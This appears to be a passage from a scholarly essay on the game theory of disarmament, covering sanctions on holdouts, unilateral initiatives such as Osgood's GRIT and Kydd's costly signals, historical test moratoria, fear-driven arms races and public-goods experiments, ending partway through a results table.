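Sanctions that would ruin a small state may barely inconvenience a large one. Suppose that one state in version B loses only 0.1 to each punisher, instead of 0.5. If all nine others disarm and punish it, that state still gets 10.1 by staying armed, compared with 9 by disarming. Each of the nine would have to impose more than twice as large a loss, about 0.22, before it would disarm. This is the Foole's case, in which a party's position lets it ignore the power of others.

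Hobbes's answer, that nobody can survive alone, fits people better than states, because even the strongest person is vulnerable while asleep. A great power may have allies who depend on it too heavily to desert it. But it may also depend on foreign trade, so external penalties could affect it even if military pressure would not. In Nordhaus's model, for example, the United States, the world's largest economy, gives way to a 4 percent tariff.

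The weaker states could instead leave the strong holdout alone and penalize only one another. Each of the nine would then get 8 by staying disarmed and only 6 by rearming, so they would stay disarmed. They could tolerate up to four strong holdouts this way. If they also punished the strong holdouts, losing 0.2 each, they could tolerate only three, because the loss would make disarming less attractive. These figures assume that a strong armed state is no more dangerous to its neighbors than a weak one, so they are probably too optimistic.

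Such an exemption is also hard to defend as a principle, since Hobbes lets nobody keep a right that he would deny to others. Even if people are unequal, he argues, those who think themselves equal will accept peace only on equal terms. Weaker governments may well refuse to punish one another for having weapons that a great power keeps openly. But if the alternative is that all ten stay armed at 2 each, some might accept the unfairness.

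### Enforcement as a threat or a pretext

The means of punishing a holdout may themselves be dangerous. A state that has disarmed can't impose a military penalty. If some states keep weapons to enforce the rule, the others have only their word that the weapons are for that purpose, and the security dilemma returns. Hobbes avoids this problem by leaving arms with a sovereign who never disarms, but few governments would accept a world sovereign. Trade penalties are a better answer if they are strong enough.

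A government can also use enforcement as a pretext for attacking a rival or protecting its own industries. Roberts says that the United States prefers to enforce arms control unilaterally when it takes an interest at all. He cites the American bombing of a pharmaceutical plant in Sudan, which the Clinton administration could not persuade critics had been involved in weapons work. Even a government acting in good faith would be judging a case in which it had a stake.

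Hobbes anticipated this problem, and several of his laws of nature guard against it. Under these laws, no one may judge his own cause, and people in a dispute must submit to an arbitrator who would not profit from either side's victory. Punishment must aim to correct the offender or guide others, never to take revenge for its own sake. People should pardon offenders who repent and give assurances for the future. Applied to a disarmament treaty, this would mean independent inspectors, penalties fixed in advance, and an end to sanctions as soon as a holdout complied.

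The United Nations Security Council comes closest to being such an arbitrator, and Roberts describes it as the court of last resort for several arms treaties. But its permanent members can veto any action against themselves, so it offers the least protection against the holdouts that are hardest to punish. Roberts thought the Council's success would depend on whether the major powers saw enough of a stake in arms control to cooperate.

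Penalties may be unfair even when nobody abuses them. In about 12 percent of the cases Nordhaus examined, a region ended up worse off than if no country had cooperated. South Africa and the region he calls Eurasia lost most often, because their economies emit so much carbon that they had to pay heavily either to join or to stay out. A small state surrounded by enemies might likewise lose whether it joined a disarmament club or stayed out, even though it had broken no promise. Compensation could address this unfairness, but Nordhaus leaves it out of his scheme because he thinks members would keep forming new majorities to divide the gains differently.

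Requiring a quorum before anyone punishes is a more practical protection against pretexts, since a government would have to convince several others that a penalty was justified. Boyd and colleagues note that people in small societies seldom punish unless most of the group considers the punishment legitimate. But a quorum delays every penalty until enough states have joined, so the first few would have to disarm while they were still better off staying armed.

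## The view that someone has to disarm first

If each of ten states waits for seven others to scrap their missiles, none of them will scrap any. Advocates of unilateral action conclude that someone has to disarm without waiting for the others. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz says in *Unilateral Initiatives* that these advocates believe, but seldom state outright, that old hostility and fear rule out joint disarmament until one side starts to ease them. He adds that they know going first is dangerous but think continuing the arms race is more dangerous, and that they clearly expect the other side to follow.

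This argument works against waiting for others to act, but not against waiting for them to commit. If a treaty takes effect only once eight states have signed, all eight can disarm together. Each then has the seven others it was waiting for, and the first to sign risks almost nothing. Going first matters when no such treaty is available, perhaps because the governments distrust one another too much to negotiate one. Even then, one state may not be enough, because no others will follow unless some of them have low thresholds and are willing to disarm when few states have.

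Gauthier points out that a state whose policy is to disarm when it expects its rival to disarm can also go first by mistake, because its expectation may be wrong.

### Three ways to go first

A government might give up its weapons because it thinks keeping them is wrong, whatever its rivals do. It might instead give up a small part of its arsenal, invite its rivals to match it, and keep the rest in the meantime. Or it might try a halt for a set period and start again if nobody follows.

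A state needs much less confidence that others will follow if it can rearm when they don't. Suppose that version A, the assurance game, repeats for twenty years, and that one state disarms in the first year while the other nine stay armed. It gets 0 that year instead of 6.5. If the nine then join it, it gains 2.5 in each of the remaining nineteen years, a total of 47.5. If they don't, it rearms and loses only the 6.5. Disarming first is therefore worthwhile if the chance that the others will join is above about 14 percent. A state that had sworn never to rearm would lose 130 over the twenty years if nobody followed, so the chance would have to be above 76 percent.

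These figures are based on the assumption that a year without arms does no permanent harm. That is reasonable for a halt to nuclear tests, but a state with an enemy next door might not get the chance to rearm if it scrapped its whole arsenal.

### Disarming whatever the others do

The philosopher Douglas Lackey argued in *Missiles and Morals* (*Philosophy and Public Affairs*, summer 1982) that the United States should give up its nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union kept its own. Summarizing the argument in *Immoral Risks* (1985), he wrote that a nuclear war between two armed superpowers would kill at least fifteen times as many people as a Soviet attack on a disarmed United States. If lives matter most, deterrence is better only if it makes a two-sided war less than one-fifteenth as likely as a one-sided attack would be after disarmament, and Lackey did not believe it did.

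If disarmament carried a 15 percent chance of attack, for example, the chance of war under deterrence would have to be below 1 percent for deterrence to cause fewer deaths on average. At 2 percent, it would cause twice as many as disarmament.

The philosophers Russell Hardin and Gregory Kavka replied in the summer of 1983, and Lackey answered both in the same issue, in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983). The dispute is about several steps in the argument.

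Lackey compares unilateral disarmament with deterrence but leaves out mutual disarmament, the alternative named in Hardin's title, *Unilateral versus Mutual Disarmament*. If a government could use its missiles to bargain for joint disarmament, scrapping them unilaterally might be better than keeping them forever and still be a mistake. McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, also defended unilateral disarmament, but claimed only that it was better than existing American policy. He allowed that a minimal arsenal, just large enough to deter a nuclear attack, might be better than either.

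Another question is how to choose when nobody knows the probabilities. Kavka argued in 1980 that maximizing expected value is not a plausible rule for such a choice, and that a government facing two possible disasters should pick the policy least likely to lead to either. With a 2 percent chance of war under deterrence and a 15 percent chance of attack after disarmament, Kavka's rule favors deterrence, while minimizing expected deaths favors disarmament. So the two philosophers could have agreed on every figure and still disagreed about what to do. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, describes the general choice as between a lesser risk of a greater harm and a greater risk of a lesser harm, and thinks reasonable people can disagree about it.

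Lackey considered lives the primary effect to compare, but acknowledged that many people also worried about nuclear blackmail. McMahan included Soviet domination in the comparison. He argued that nuclear war would be far worse, above all because it might prevent future generations from existing. A higher chance of domination would therefore be worth accepting, provided that the increase was not significantly greater than the fall in the chance of war. But he conceded that if war was already very unlikely under deterrence, disarmament could not reduce the chance by much, and the argument might fail. He thought war was fairly likely, partly because false alarms were frequent and deterrence encouraged more countries to acquire the bomb.

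These arguments make disarmament depend on estimates that nobody can check. Lackey later argued instead from fairness to bystanders. By his count, the five nuclear powers had a third of the world's population. The other two thirds lived with the danger of their weapons and could not impose a similar danger in return. If deterrence is wrong because of this unfairness, a rival's missiles do not excuse keeping one's own, since many of the people at risk belong to neither side. This is probably the best basis for an unconditional duty to disarm, but it does not ensure that anyone else will follow.

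### Osgood's graduated steps

The psychologist Charles Osgood wanted a first step that a government could take without giving up its defenses. In *An Alternative to War or Surrender* (1962), he proposed graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction (GRIT), which he called an arms race in reverse.

One government begins by announcing that it will take a small conciliatory step on a particular date. It invites the other side to respond, though not necessarily in the same way, and takes the step on schedule whether or not the other side has promised anything. The next step can be larger if the other side reciprocates; otherwise the government keeps its later steps small. Osgood wanted the steps to be varied and easy to verify, and insisted that none should weaken a country's ability to retaliate against a nuclear attack.

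Only the first few moves in GRIT are unconditional, and the size of each later step depends on the rival's response. Without the announcements, rivals may overlook a concession or take it for a trick. Downs, Rocke and Siverson (1985) include imperfect intelligence and problems of interpretation among the uncertainties that complicate efforts to slow an arms race. GRIT still has supporters, and Peace Magazine's *Escalation or Reconciliation* presents it as an alternative to military escalation in Ukraine.

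A first step small enough to be safe may also be too small to convince anyone, because a government that plans to cheat could safely take it too.

### When a first step is convincing

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, Kydd (2000) worked out when a state can build trust by taking a risky step. His central result is that trustworthy states can reassure one another if they are more willing than untrustworthy states to take risks for the sake of mutual cooperation. The step must be risky enough that a state bent on exploitation would refuse it, but not so risky that a trustworthy state would refuse it too.

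A simplified example with two states uses Moehler's payoffs. Each state gets 4 if both disarm, 0 if neither does, and −2 if it disarms alone. A trustworthy state gets 3 if it stays armed while the other disarms, and an exploiter gets 6. Each state thinks the other is equally likely to be trustworthy or an exploiter. If there were only one round, even two trustworthy states would stay armed, because each would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the other would disarm.

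Now suppose they disarm in two rounds, with part of the payoffs at stake in the first and the rest in the second. In the first round, trustworthy rivals disarm and exploiters don't. In the second, a trustworthy state disarms only if the other disarmed in the first. The table shows a state's expected payoffs over both rounds.

| Share at stake in round one | Trustworthy, disarms | Trustworthy, stays armed | Exploiter, disarms and then cheats | Exploiter, stays armed |
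|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.5 | 0.75 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.6 | 2.1 |
| 90% | 1.1 | 1.35 | 1.2 | 2.7 |

If half the payoffs are at stake in the first round, an exploiter does best by disarming then and cheating in the second, so disarming doesn't show that a state is trustworthy. If 90 percent are at stake, even a trustworthy state finds disarming in the first round too risky. Between 60 and 80 percent, only trustworthy states disarm in the first round, so each state learns which type the other is. If the states choose the share well, trustworthy states can reassure each other this way whenever each initially thinks the other is more than about 22 percent likely to be trustworthy.

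The numbers are a problem for Osgood because an exploiter would risk a tenth of the payoffs to set up a larger betrayal. He could answer that a long series of steps adds up to a large sacrifice, but an exploiter may keep matching the steps until the most valuable one and then defect.

A first step can also stop being a useful sign of trustworthiness if the rival waits to see it before responding. In the example, an exploiter gets 2.1 by staying armed when 70 percent is at stake, because a trustworthy rival may disarm at the same moment. If the rival waits, an exploiter gets nothing by staying armed, but 1.6 by taking the first step if the rival trusts it. The exploiter would therefore do better to take the step too, and the rival can no longer tell from the step which kind of state it faces. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* identifies a similar tension between encouraging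 cooperation now and building trust for later.

A state that goes first alone would therefore do better to give up something useful mainly for attack. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* discusses the reassurance strategies of the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, who promised in December 1988 to withdraw six tank divisions from Eastern Europe. Western governments feared those divisions because they could lead an invasion, so a Soviet government planning one would have wanted to keep them.

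Some evidence suggests that people respond to costly steps as the theory predicts. *Signaling under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) tested Kydd's model in the laboratory and found strong support for the direction of the effects it predicts. But the public may be harder to persuade. *Price of Peace* (2020) describes two survey experiments in which Americans considered the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran. The people most likely to change their beliefs were those who needed reassurance least, so costly signals pushed opinion further apart. A first step might win over a rival's doves but leave its hawks, who may be in charge, as suspicious as before.

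### Kennedy's pledge of 1963

On June 10, 1963, President Kennedy announced that the United States would not test nuclear weapons in the atmosphere as long as other countries did not. The Soviet Union also refrained, and eight weeks later the two countries and Britain signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. Supporters of GRIT often cite this as a success. The pledge fits Osgood's rules because Kennedy announced it in advance, could reverse it, and left American nuclear forces intact.

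It is less clear that the pledge caused the treaty. Kennedy said in the same speech that the three governments had already agreed to hold talks in Moscow, and the Cuban missile crisis of the previous October had frightened both superpowers. Kennedy also gave up little by making the pledge, because neither superpower had tested in the atmosphere since the end of 1962. The pledge may well have made the talks easier, but the governments were already looking for an agreement. Their example did not bring in everyone else, since France went on testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

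### The Soviet test moratorium of 1985–87

Gorbachev halted all Soviet nuclear tests on August 6, 1985, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima. The halt was to last until the end of the year, or longer if the United States joined. The Reagan administration declined. It said it needed tests to keep its weapons reliable, doubted it could verify a ban, and pointed out that the Soviet Union had tested heavily just beforehand. Gorbachev extended the halt several times while the United States carried out more than twenty tests. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

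Kydd's model suggests one explanation. If Soviet scientists had just finished the tests they needed, even a government with no interest in a ban would have lost little by pausing, so the pause was weak evidence of good faith. But the Reagan administration may simply have preferred to keep testing whatever the Soviet Union did, in which case no pause could have persuaded it, however much the Soviet Union gave up.

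The moratorium did have one useful result. In 1986 the Soviet government let a private group of American scientists install seismic instruments near its main test site in Kazakhstan, which weakened the objection that nobody could verify a ban. The moratorium probably deserves little credit for the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which covered different weapons and was negotiated separately.

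### The reciprocal withdrawals of 1991

On September 27, 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove tactical nuclear weapons from its surface ships. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev responded eight days later with similar measures, and the two countries began withdrawing thousands of weapons without negotiating a treaty.

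Of the three cases, this one offers the best evidence that the first step prompted the second, because the Soviet response was quick and covered many of the same weapons. But both governments had other reasons to act. After the failed coup in Moscow that August, they feared that someone might seize warheads as the Soviet Union broke up. The Warsaw Pact had already dissolved, so short-range American missiles in Germany had little purpose left. Bush might therefore have wanted to withdraw the weapons he gave up anyway, and his announcement probably affected how quickly and how deeply the Soviets cut more than whether they cut at all.

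Gorbachev's response also included a new one-year halt to nuclear tests, and this time others followed. France suspended its tests in April 1992, and the U.S. Congress imposed a halt that autumn. The offer was much like the one Reagan had turned down, but the Cold War was over, which suggests that the other side's willingness to follow mattered more than the step itself.

Bush and Gorbachev could act within days partly because they did not require inspections. Western governments later complained that they could not tell whether Russia had kept all its promises.

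## Can fear alone keep a race going?

Suppose two states would each rather disarm together than be the only one armed. Each then has no reason to arm except fear that the other will. Scholars disagree about whether that fear can sustain an arms race. If it can, states that all sincerely accept a conditional disarmament rule may still keep waiting for one another. If it can't, a lasting race suggests that at least one state wants to be ahead.

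### How much confidence disarming takes

Suppose that disarming is worth 4 to a state if the other state also disarms and 0 if it doesn't, while keeping arms is worth 3 either way. If the other state disarms with probability *p*, disarming is worth 4*p* on average. A state should therefore disarm only if it thinks *p* is above three quarters.

Joint disarmament and joint armament are both equilibria. In a symmetric game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one in which each state takes the action it would choose if it thought the other was equally likely to disarm or keep its arms. With that belief, disarming is worth 2 on average and keeping arms is worth 3, so joint armament is risk-dominant, although both states prefer joint disarmament.

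Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare also define *p*-dominance, which measures how confident each player must be that the other will play its part in an equilibrium. Here each state must be at least 75 percent confident that the other will disarm before it disarms too, while 25 percent confidence that the other will stay armed is enough for it to stay armed. Two old allies might easily reach 75 percent, so risk dominance alone doesn't prove that they will arm.

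### Offense and defense

How confident a state must be that the other will disarm depends on what happens to it if it disarms alone. If its payoff in that case is 2 instead of 0, the required probability falls from 75 to 50 percent. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. After the Napoleonic Wars, for example, Britain could wait for an aggressor to show its intentions because it was an island, but Austria could not because it had strong neighbors.

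Jervis identified two conditions that determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is whether it is easier to take territory or to hold it, known as the offense-defense balance. If a state can offset each dollar of its rival's attacking forces with 50 cents of defenses, a rival's extra $100 million leads to a response of $50 million, then one of $25 million, and the race dies out. If offsetting each dollar takes $1.20, every response is larger than the last. The balance also determines whether striking first brings an advantage, which can turn a crisis into a war.

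The other condition is whether states can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Forts can't occupy a neighbor's land, so a state that builds them becomes safer without threatening anyone. When the difference is clear, peaceful states can recognize one another by what they buy. But it is often unclear. Egypt, for example, could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without anti-aircraft missiles, which seem purely defensive.

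| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Doubly dangerous, as in Europe before 1914 | A milder dilemma, as in most periods of history |
| Weapons can be told apart | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible | Doubly stable |

Leaders' beliefs matter as well as technology. In 1914 European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly, and they learned too late that trenches and machine guns favored the defender. Jervis argues that nuclear weapons have an effect similar to strong defenses, because neither side can gain by attacking if the other can retaliate.

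This suggests that drafters could make a disarmament rule easier to follow by choosing the right weapons for it to cover. Most delegates at the disarmament conferences between the world wars agreed that heavy tanks and mobile heavy guns were particularly useful for attack. A state that gave up only those weapons would still have its forts if its rivals cheated, so it would need less confidence that they would comply.

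### When the payoffs are slightly uncertain

*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (Carlsson and van Damme, 1993) gives a reason to expect the risk-dominant outcome. In a global game, the payoffs are drawn at random from a range, and each player observes them with a small error.

Suppose the payoff for keeping arms is *x* instead of 3. If *x* is above 4, a state will keep its arms whatever the other does. Below 4, doubt spreads as in the example of sanctions on Syria. A state that estimates *x* at just under 4 sees about an even chance that the other's estimate is above 4. Disarming is then worth only about 2, so the state keeps its arms. The same reasoning applies to lower and lower estimates until *x* reaches 2, where an even chance of joint disarmament is worth exactly as much as keeping arms.

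A state also disarms whatever the other does if *x* is below zero, and similar reasoning leads every state with an estimate below 2 to disarm. But when *x* is 3, both states stay armed, even if their errors are tiny and each is nearly certain that both would do better by disarming. Carlsson and van Damme proved that in games with two players and two actions, the players must choose the risk-dominant action as the errors shrink to zero.

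According to *Global Games with Strategic Substitutes*, in 2003 Frankel and colleagues extended the result to games with many players in which one player taking an action makes the others more willing to take it too.

Public information can weaken the conclusion that fear alone keeps a race going. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, note that a sufficiently precise public signal may restore both equilibria, the one where states arm and the one where they disarm. Shared inspectors who published their findings might therefore give states a chance to disarm together, although each state would still need to trust the others to do so.

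### How doubt spreads

Fear can also spread because states don't know what kind of rival they face. Suppose a tenth of possible opponents never disarm, each of the rest disarms only if it thinks its rival is likely enough to do the same, and the minimum probability they require is spread evenly from 0 to 1.

If every state expected all the others to disarm, all the willing states would do so, or 0.9 of the total. If states expected 0.9 to disarm, only nine tenths of the willing states would, or 0.81 of the total. If they expected 0.81, only 0.729 would, and so on. After seven steps the share is below half, and the only expectation that would prove correct is zero. If only one state in a hundred never disarmed, the share would take 69 steps to fall below half, but it would still end at zero. Nobody has to be cheated for this to happen, because each state can work it out in advance.

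This is Granovetter's cascade in reverse, and it also depends on how the thresholds are distributed. Suppose that the willing states' required probabilities range only from 0 to 0.8. An expected compliance of 0.9 then exceeds what any of them requires, so they all disarm and expected compliance stays at 0.9. Strong defenses can therefore do more than reassure the most nervous states. By lowering the highest probability that any willing state requires, they can stop doubt from spreading to the others. Even with the wider range, governments may not reason far enough ahead for doubt to spread to everyone. If they stopped after two steps, 81 percent would disarm.

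Hun Chung argued in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015) that Hobbes attributed war to this kind of uncertainty. On Chung's Bayesian reading, people assign probabilities to the kinds of person they might meet, and conflict can become universal even if most people would strictly prefer to cooperate. Chung thinks the value people place on their own lives is central to this result.

The two-party example shows why fear alone might keep a race going. If disarming alone probably means death and is worth −9 instead of 0, the required probability that the other side disarms rises to about 92 percent. If one opponent in ten never disarms, that probability is at most 90 percent, so even a person who trusts everybody else should stay armed. With stakes this high, a person can reach that conclusion without a long chain of reasoning.

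### A race that almost nobody wants

Baliga and Sjöström proved that a race can be certain even when states that always prefer to arm are extremely rare. In their model, two states simultaneously decide whether to build a new weapon. If neither builds, both get 0. A state that holds back while the other builds loses *d*. Building costs *c*, and a state that builds alone gains a small amount, *µ*. Each state knows its own cost but not its rival's, and the two costs are independent.

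Every possible cost is below *d*, so a state builds if it is sure its rival will. A state with a cost below *µ* builds regardless of what it expects its rival to do. Let *F*(*c*) be the probability that a rival's cost is *c* or less. Baliga and Sjöström's multiplier condition is that *F*(*c*)*d* ≥ *c* for every possible cost *c*. By the theorem, if this condition holds, the only equilibrium is for all states to build, however small *µ* is.

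Suppose *d* is 10, costs range evenly from 0 to 8, and *µ* is 0.01. Only one state in 800 builds whatever its rival does. But a state with a cost of 4 knows that half of its possible rivals have lower costs. If all of those build, holding back would lose it 5 on average, more than the 4 it costs to build. The same is true at every other cost: if all rivals with lower costs build, building is the better choice. Starting from the one state in 800, the share that should build passes half after twenty steps of reasoning and reaches 100% after twenty-three.

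In this example, two states with costs of 6 would both build, although joint restraint is risk-dominant between them. If the other state were equally likely to build or hold back, each would lose 5 on average by holding back and 5.995 by building. They build because neither knows that the other's cost is so high.

These conditions are demanding, however, and fear stops spreading if low costs are rare enough. Suppose that only a quarter of rivals have costs below 4. A state with a cost of 4 would then expect to lose just 2.5 by holding back, so the multiplier condition fails. It also fails if both states' costs are very likely to be close to the same known figure. Fear cannot spread at all if one state's preferences are common knowledge, which makes openness by even one side more valuable than it might seem.

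### Why unverified messages can help

Talk would seem useless here, since every state wants its rival to hold back, whether or not it plans to arm itself. The game theorist Robert Aumann made this point about the stag hunt in 1990. Baliga and Sjöström confirm that a race would still be certain under the most obvious arrangement, in which tough states announce that they are tough and peaceful states that they are peaceful.

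They found a less obvious arrangement that works when *µ* is small enough. Before deciding, each state announces that it is a "hawk" or a "dove", but the announcement is not binding. With the numbers above, the states divide as follows.

| Kind of state | Cost of building | Share | Message | Builds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.50 | 6% | Dove | Always |
| Fairly tough | 0.50 to 0.64 | 2% | Hawk | Unless the rival also says hawk |
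| Normal | Above 0.64 | 92% | Dove | Only if the rival says hawk |

Very tough states pretend to be doves because that makes their rivals most likely to hold back. Fairly tough states care more about matching what their rivals do, and calling themselves hawks guarantees that they will. Normal states don't call themselves hawks because that would draw them into more races.

Fear stops spreading because the fairly tough states are honest. A normal state that hears "dove" has about a 6 percent chance of facing a very tough rival, so it loses 0.63 on average by holding back, slightly less than it would lose by building. Without messages a race was certain, but with them neither state builds about 85 percent of the time, both build about 4 percent of the time, and only one builds in the remaining 11 percent.

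Those 11 percent are the drawback of the arrangement. Baliga and Sjöström show that if talk prevents any races, the most aggressive states must sometimes arm against peaceful ones. Their example is Hitler, who agreed in 1935 to limit the German navy to 35 percent of the British fleet without intending to keep to it. Talk can also fail because states may ignore the messages, and in another equilibrium it prevents only about half of the races. The model therefore supports negotiation only where aggressive states are rare enough for the others to take the risk.

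### The objection that the race is a prisoner's dilemma

All of these results assume that most states would rather disarm together than be the only one armed, which may not be true in many arms races. In a prisoner's dilemma such as version B, reassurance achieves nothing. Baliga and Sjöström agree that communication is useless there, and say that a large advantage from striking first makes a prisoner's dilemma more likely. They assume that distrust causes wars and don't claim to show it.

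Mistaking one game for the other can be disastrous. Jervis thought that British leaders treated Hitler as an insecure defender of the existing order, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. Their policy would have suited a Germany with limited grievances, but it helped to destroy Europe.

The line between a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game is not always sharp. Lukyanov and Li (2025), in *Belief Diversity and Cooperation*, study a prisoner's dilemma in which some players are honest and always cooperate, and anyone who exploits an honest player suffers a moral penalty. In one of their examples, mutual cooperation is worth 1, exploiting an ordinary player is worth 3, and the moral penalty is 50. Once the chance of meeting an honest player passes 4 percent (the gain of 2 divided by 50), a player becomes more willing to cooperate when the other does, as in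 an assurance game. A moral penalty of 4 would raise that threshold to 50 percent. Governments seldom feel much guilt about outwitting a rival, so the higher figure is probably the better guide.

Toughness can also make a rival back down. In *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström (2019) find that each side becomes more aggressive when it expects aggression from the other, if losses from conflict are small and moving first is a large advantage. Otherwise, expecting more aggression makes each side less aggressive.

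### Telling fear from ambition

The best evidence would be how a state behaves after reliable inspections show that its rivals have disarmed. A state that arms only out of fear should then cut back, while a state in a prisoner's dilemma should keep its weapons. Rivals seldom disarm far enough to allow this test.

The weapons a state buys are weaker evidence of its intentions. A government that chooses tanks when forts would protect it just as well invites suspicion. But Jervis points out that a peaceful state may need offensive weapons to defend an ally, and that even an aggressor like Hitler built a line of forts.

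In *The Nuclear Arms Race* (1993), the psychologist Scott Plous argued that the superpowers were in a "perceptual dilemma", in which each preferred joint disarmament to every other outcome but believed that the other would most like to be the only one armed. His evidence included a survey of U.S. senators, who tended to rate joint disarmament best for their own country while expecting Soviet leaders to prefer an advantage.

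States in a perceptual dilemma behave as they would in a prisoner's dilemma, so we can't tell the two apart by counting missiles. But unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, reassurance could work, though only if it changes what each side thinks the other wants. Kydd's risky first steps are meant to do this. The survey is suggestive, but politicians have obvious reasons to describe their own country as the peaceful one. Private records from both sides would be stronger evidence, especially discussions of what each government would do if its rival really disarmed.

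Jervis shows how a mistaken belief of this kind can last. At 1949 hearings on the NATO treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson suggested that any nation that felt threatened by the treaty must have a guilty conscience. A government that reasons this way will treat its rival's fear as proof of aggression.

### Arms races in the laboratory

Experimenters can remove the gains from aggression and see whether people still arm. In *Arms Races and Conflict*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2019) paired students for thirteen rounds. In each of the first twelve, a player earned between 1.70 and 3.40 Australian dollars and could spend a dollar on a rocket, which the instructions called a "token". A player with more rockets could pay $1.50 to strike. The victim lost all previous earnings and 90 percent of future ones, and could not strike back. If the players had equal numbers of rockets, a strike ruined both.

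The attacker took nothing from the victim, so players who cared only about money, and knew that the other did too, would neither arm nor strike. But players spent an average of $7.22 of a possible $12 on rockets, and in 13 of the 29 pairs one player struck the other. In nine of those 13, the strike came as soon as one player was a rocket ahead.

Fear is probably the main explanation, though some players may have been spiteful. Three of the strikes came in the last round, when the attacker had nothing left to fear and lost money by striking. But the theory requires a few such players, because if about one in twenty will hurt others for no gain, everyone else has a reason to buy rockets.

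The researchers then varied the conditions.

| Condition | Pairs with a strike | Average spending on rockets |
|---|---|---|
| Rockets visible | 13 of 29 | $7.22 |
| Rockets hidden | 3 of 29 | $7.60 |
| One player starts half a rocket ahead | 21 of 30 | $2.43 |
| Same head start, with trade | 7 of 26 | $3.27 |

Hiding the rockets made strikes much rarer, because nobody could be sure of having more than the other. Yet the players spent about as much as before. Secrecy therefore discouraged attacks without ending the race, which is awkward for anyone who hopes that inspections will always make rivals safer. Inspections that reveal a small lead could tempt the stronger side to use it. (The players could not scrap rockets they had bought, so inspections had no disarmament to verify.)

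In the trading condition, the two players could also divide $7 in each round as long as neither had struck. Nearly 90 percent of the divisions were equal, and players struck much less often than with the same head start but no trade. But spending on rockets did not fall significantly, so even partners who were cooperating profitably kept arming against each other.

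## What experiments show about thresholds and penalties

Abbink and colleagues gave students the means to ruin one another, but most experiments relevant to a conditional disarmament rule involve no weapons. Players decide how much of their own money to put into a fund that benefits the whole group, and contributing stands in for disarming. Researchers disagree about how many people will match what others give, whether it helps to know how much the group needs, and whether penalties bring in those who refuse.

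### How many people match what others do

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative*, gave 44 students in Zurich 20 tokens each and put them in groups of four. Each token a player contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every group member, including the contributor, so the group gained but the contributor lost 0.6. If all four gave everything, each ended up with 32 tokens, but a player who gave nothing while the other three gave everything ended up with 44. These are the incentives of version B, the prisoner's dilemma among ten states.

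Each student filled in a table saying how much they would give for every average contribution the other three might make, from 0 to 20. A die roll then determined which student in each group would contribute according to their table, while the other three each gave the amount they had chosen beforehand. They played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation.

Half of the 44 students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. Thirteen gave nothing, whatever the others did. Six matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then gave less as the others gave more, much as a state in version C, the threshold public good, loses its incentive to disarm once enough others have done so. The remaining three fitted none of these patterns.

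Only four of the conditional cooperators gave exactly what the others gave, and conditional cooperators as a whole offered more than the others' average in just 12 percent of their table entries. Fischbacher and colleagues think this incomplete matching explains why contributions decline in almost all multi-round public goods experiments. Suppose three players each give the average of what the others gave in the previous round, and a fourth never gives. If the three start at 10 tokens, they next give 6.7, then 4.4, then 3.0, and after ten rounds they give less than a fifth of a token. Free riders speed up the decline, but it can happen without them. Four players who each gave 90 percent of the others' previous average would fall from 10 tokens to 3.5 over ten rounds.

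The decline is even faster if people match the group's lowest contribution instead of its average. In an experiment by Kurzban et al. (2001), most players were willing to give about as much as the lowest contributor, or slightly more.

Later studies found more people willing to match. In 2018, Christian Thöni and Stefan Volk pooled data from many repetitions of the Zurich design and found that about six people in ten were conditional cooperators and about two in ten were free riders. That is still a lot of free riders for a rule that needs everyone to contribute. If one person in five never gives, only 41 percent of groups of four and 11 percent of groups of ten will have no free riders.

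These results count against the view that a willingness to match others is enough, at least in a prisoner's dilemma. They are weaker evidence about version A, the assurance game. A student in Zurich made the most money by giving nothing, but in version A a state pursuing its own gain would disarm once seven others had. Version A can survive at most two holdouts in a group of ten. If each state had a one-in-five chance of refusing whatever the others did, the group would stay within that limit about 68 percent of the time.

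People seem to regard matching as the right thing. Kölle and Quercia (2021), in *The Influence of Empirical and Normative Expectations on Cooperation*, had some participants play a similar game in groups of four, and asked others, who were not playing, to judge how appropriate each contribution would be and to predict what players would give. When players could see what the others had given, the judges considered matching it most appropriate and expected most players to come close. When players had to choose without knowing, the judges considered giving everything most appropriate but correctly predicted that players would give only about half.

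So people can agree on what everyone should do and still expect one another to fall short, which favors inspections over appeals to conscience.

### When the group needs everyone

Unlike the Zurich students, who could always gain by giving less, players in the experiments reported in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, 1990) had no reason to cheat on a group that was cooperating fully. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Everyone earned $1.30 a round if all chose 7 and $0.70 if all chose 1, but a player who chose 7 when anyone else chose 1 earned only 10 cents.

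This is a stag hunt in which every hunter is needed. It resembles version A with a personal threshold of nine others instead of seven. The table shows the results as summarized in Crawford's *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results* (1991). The last row comes from Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's 1991 companion study.

| Group | What determined the payoff | Result |
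|---|---|---|
| 14 to 16 players | Lowest effort | 72% at the lowest effort within ten rounds |
| Same players, effort free | Lowest effort | 96% at the highest effort by round five |
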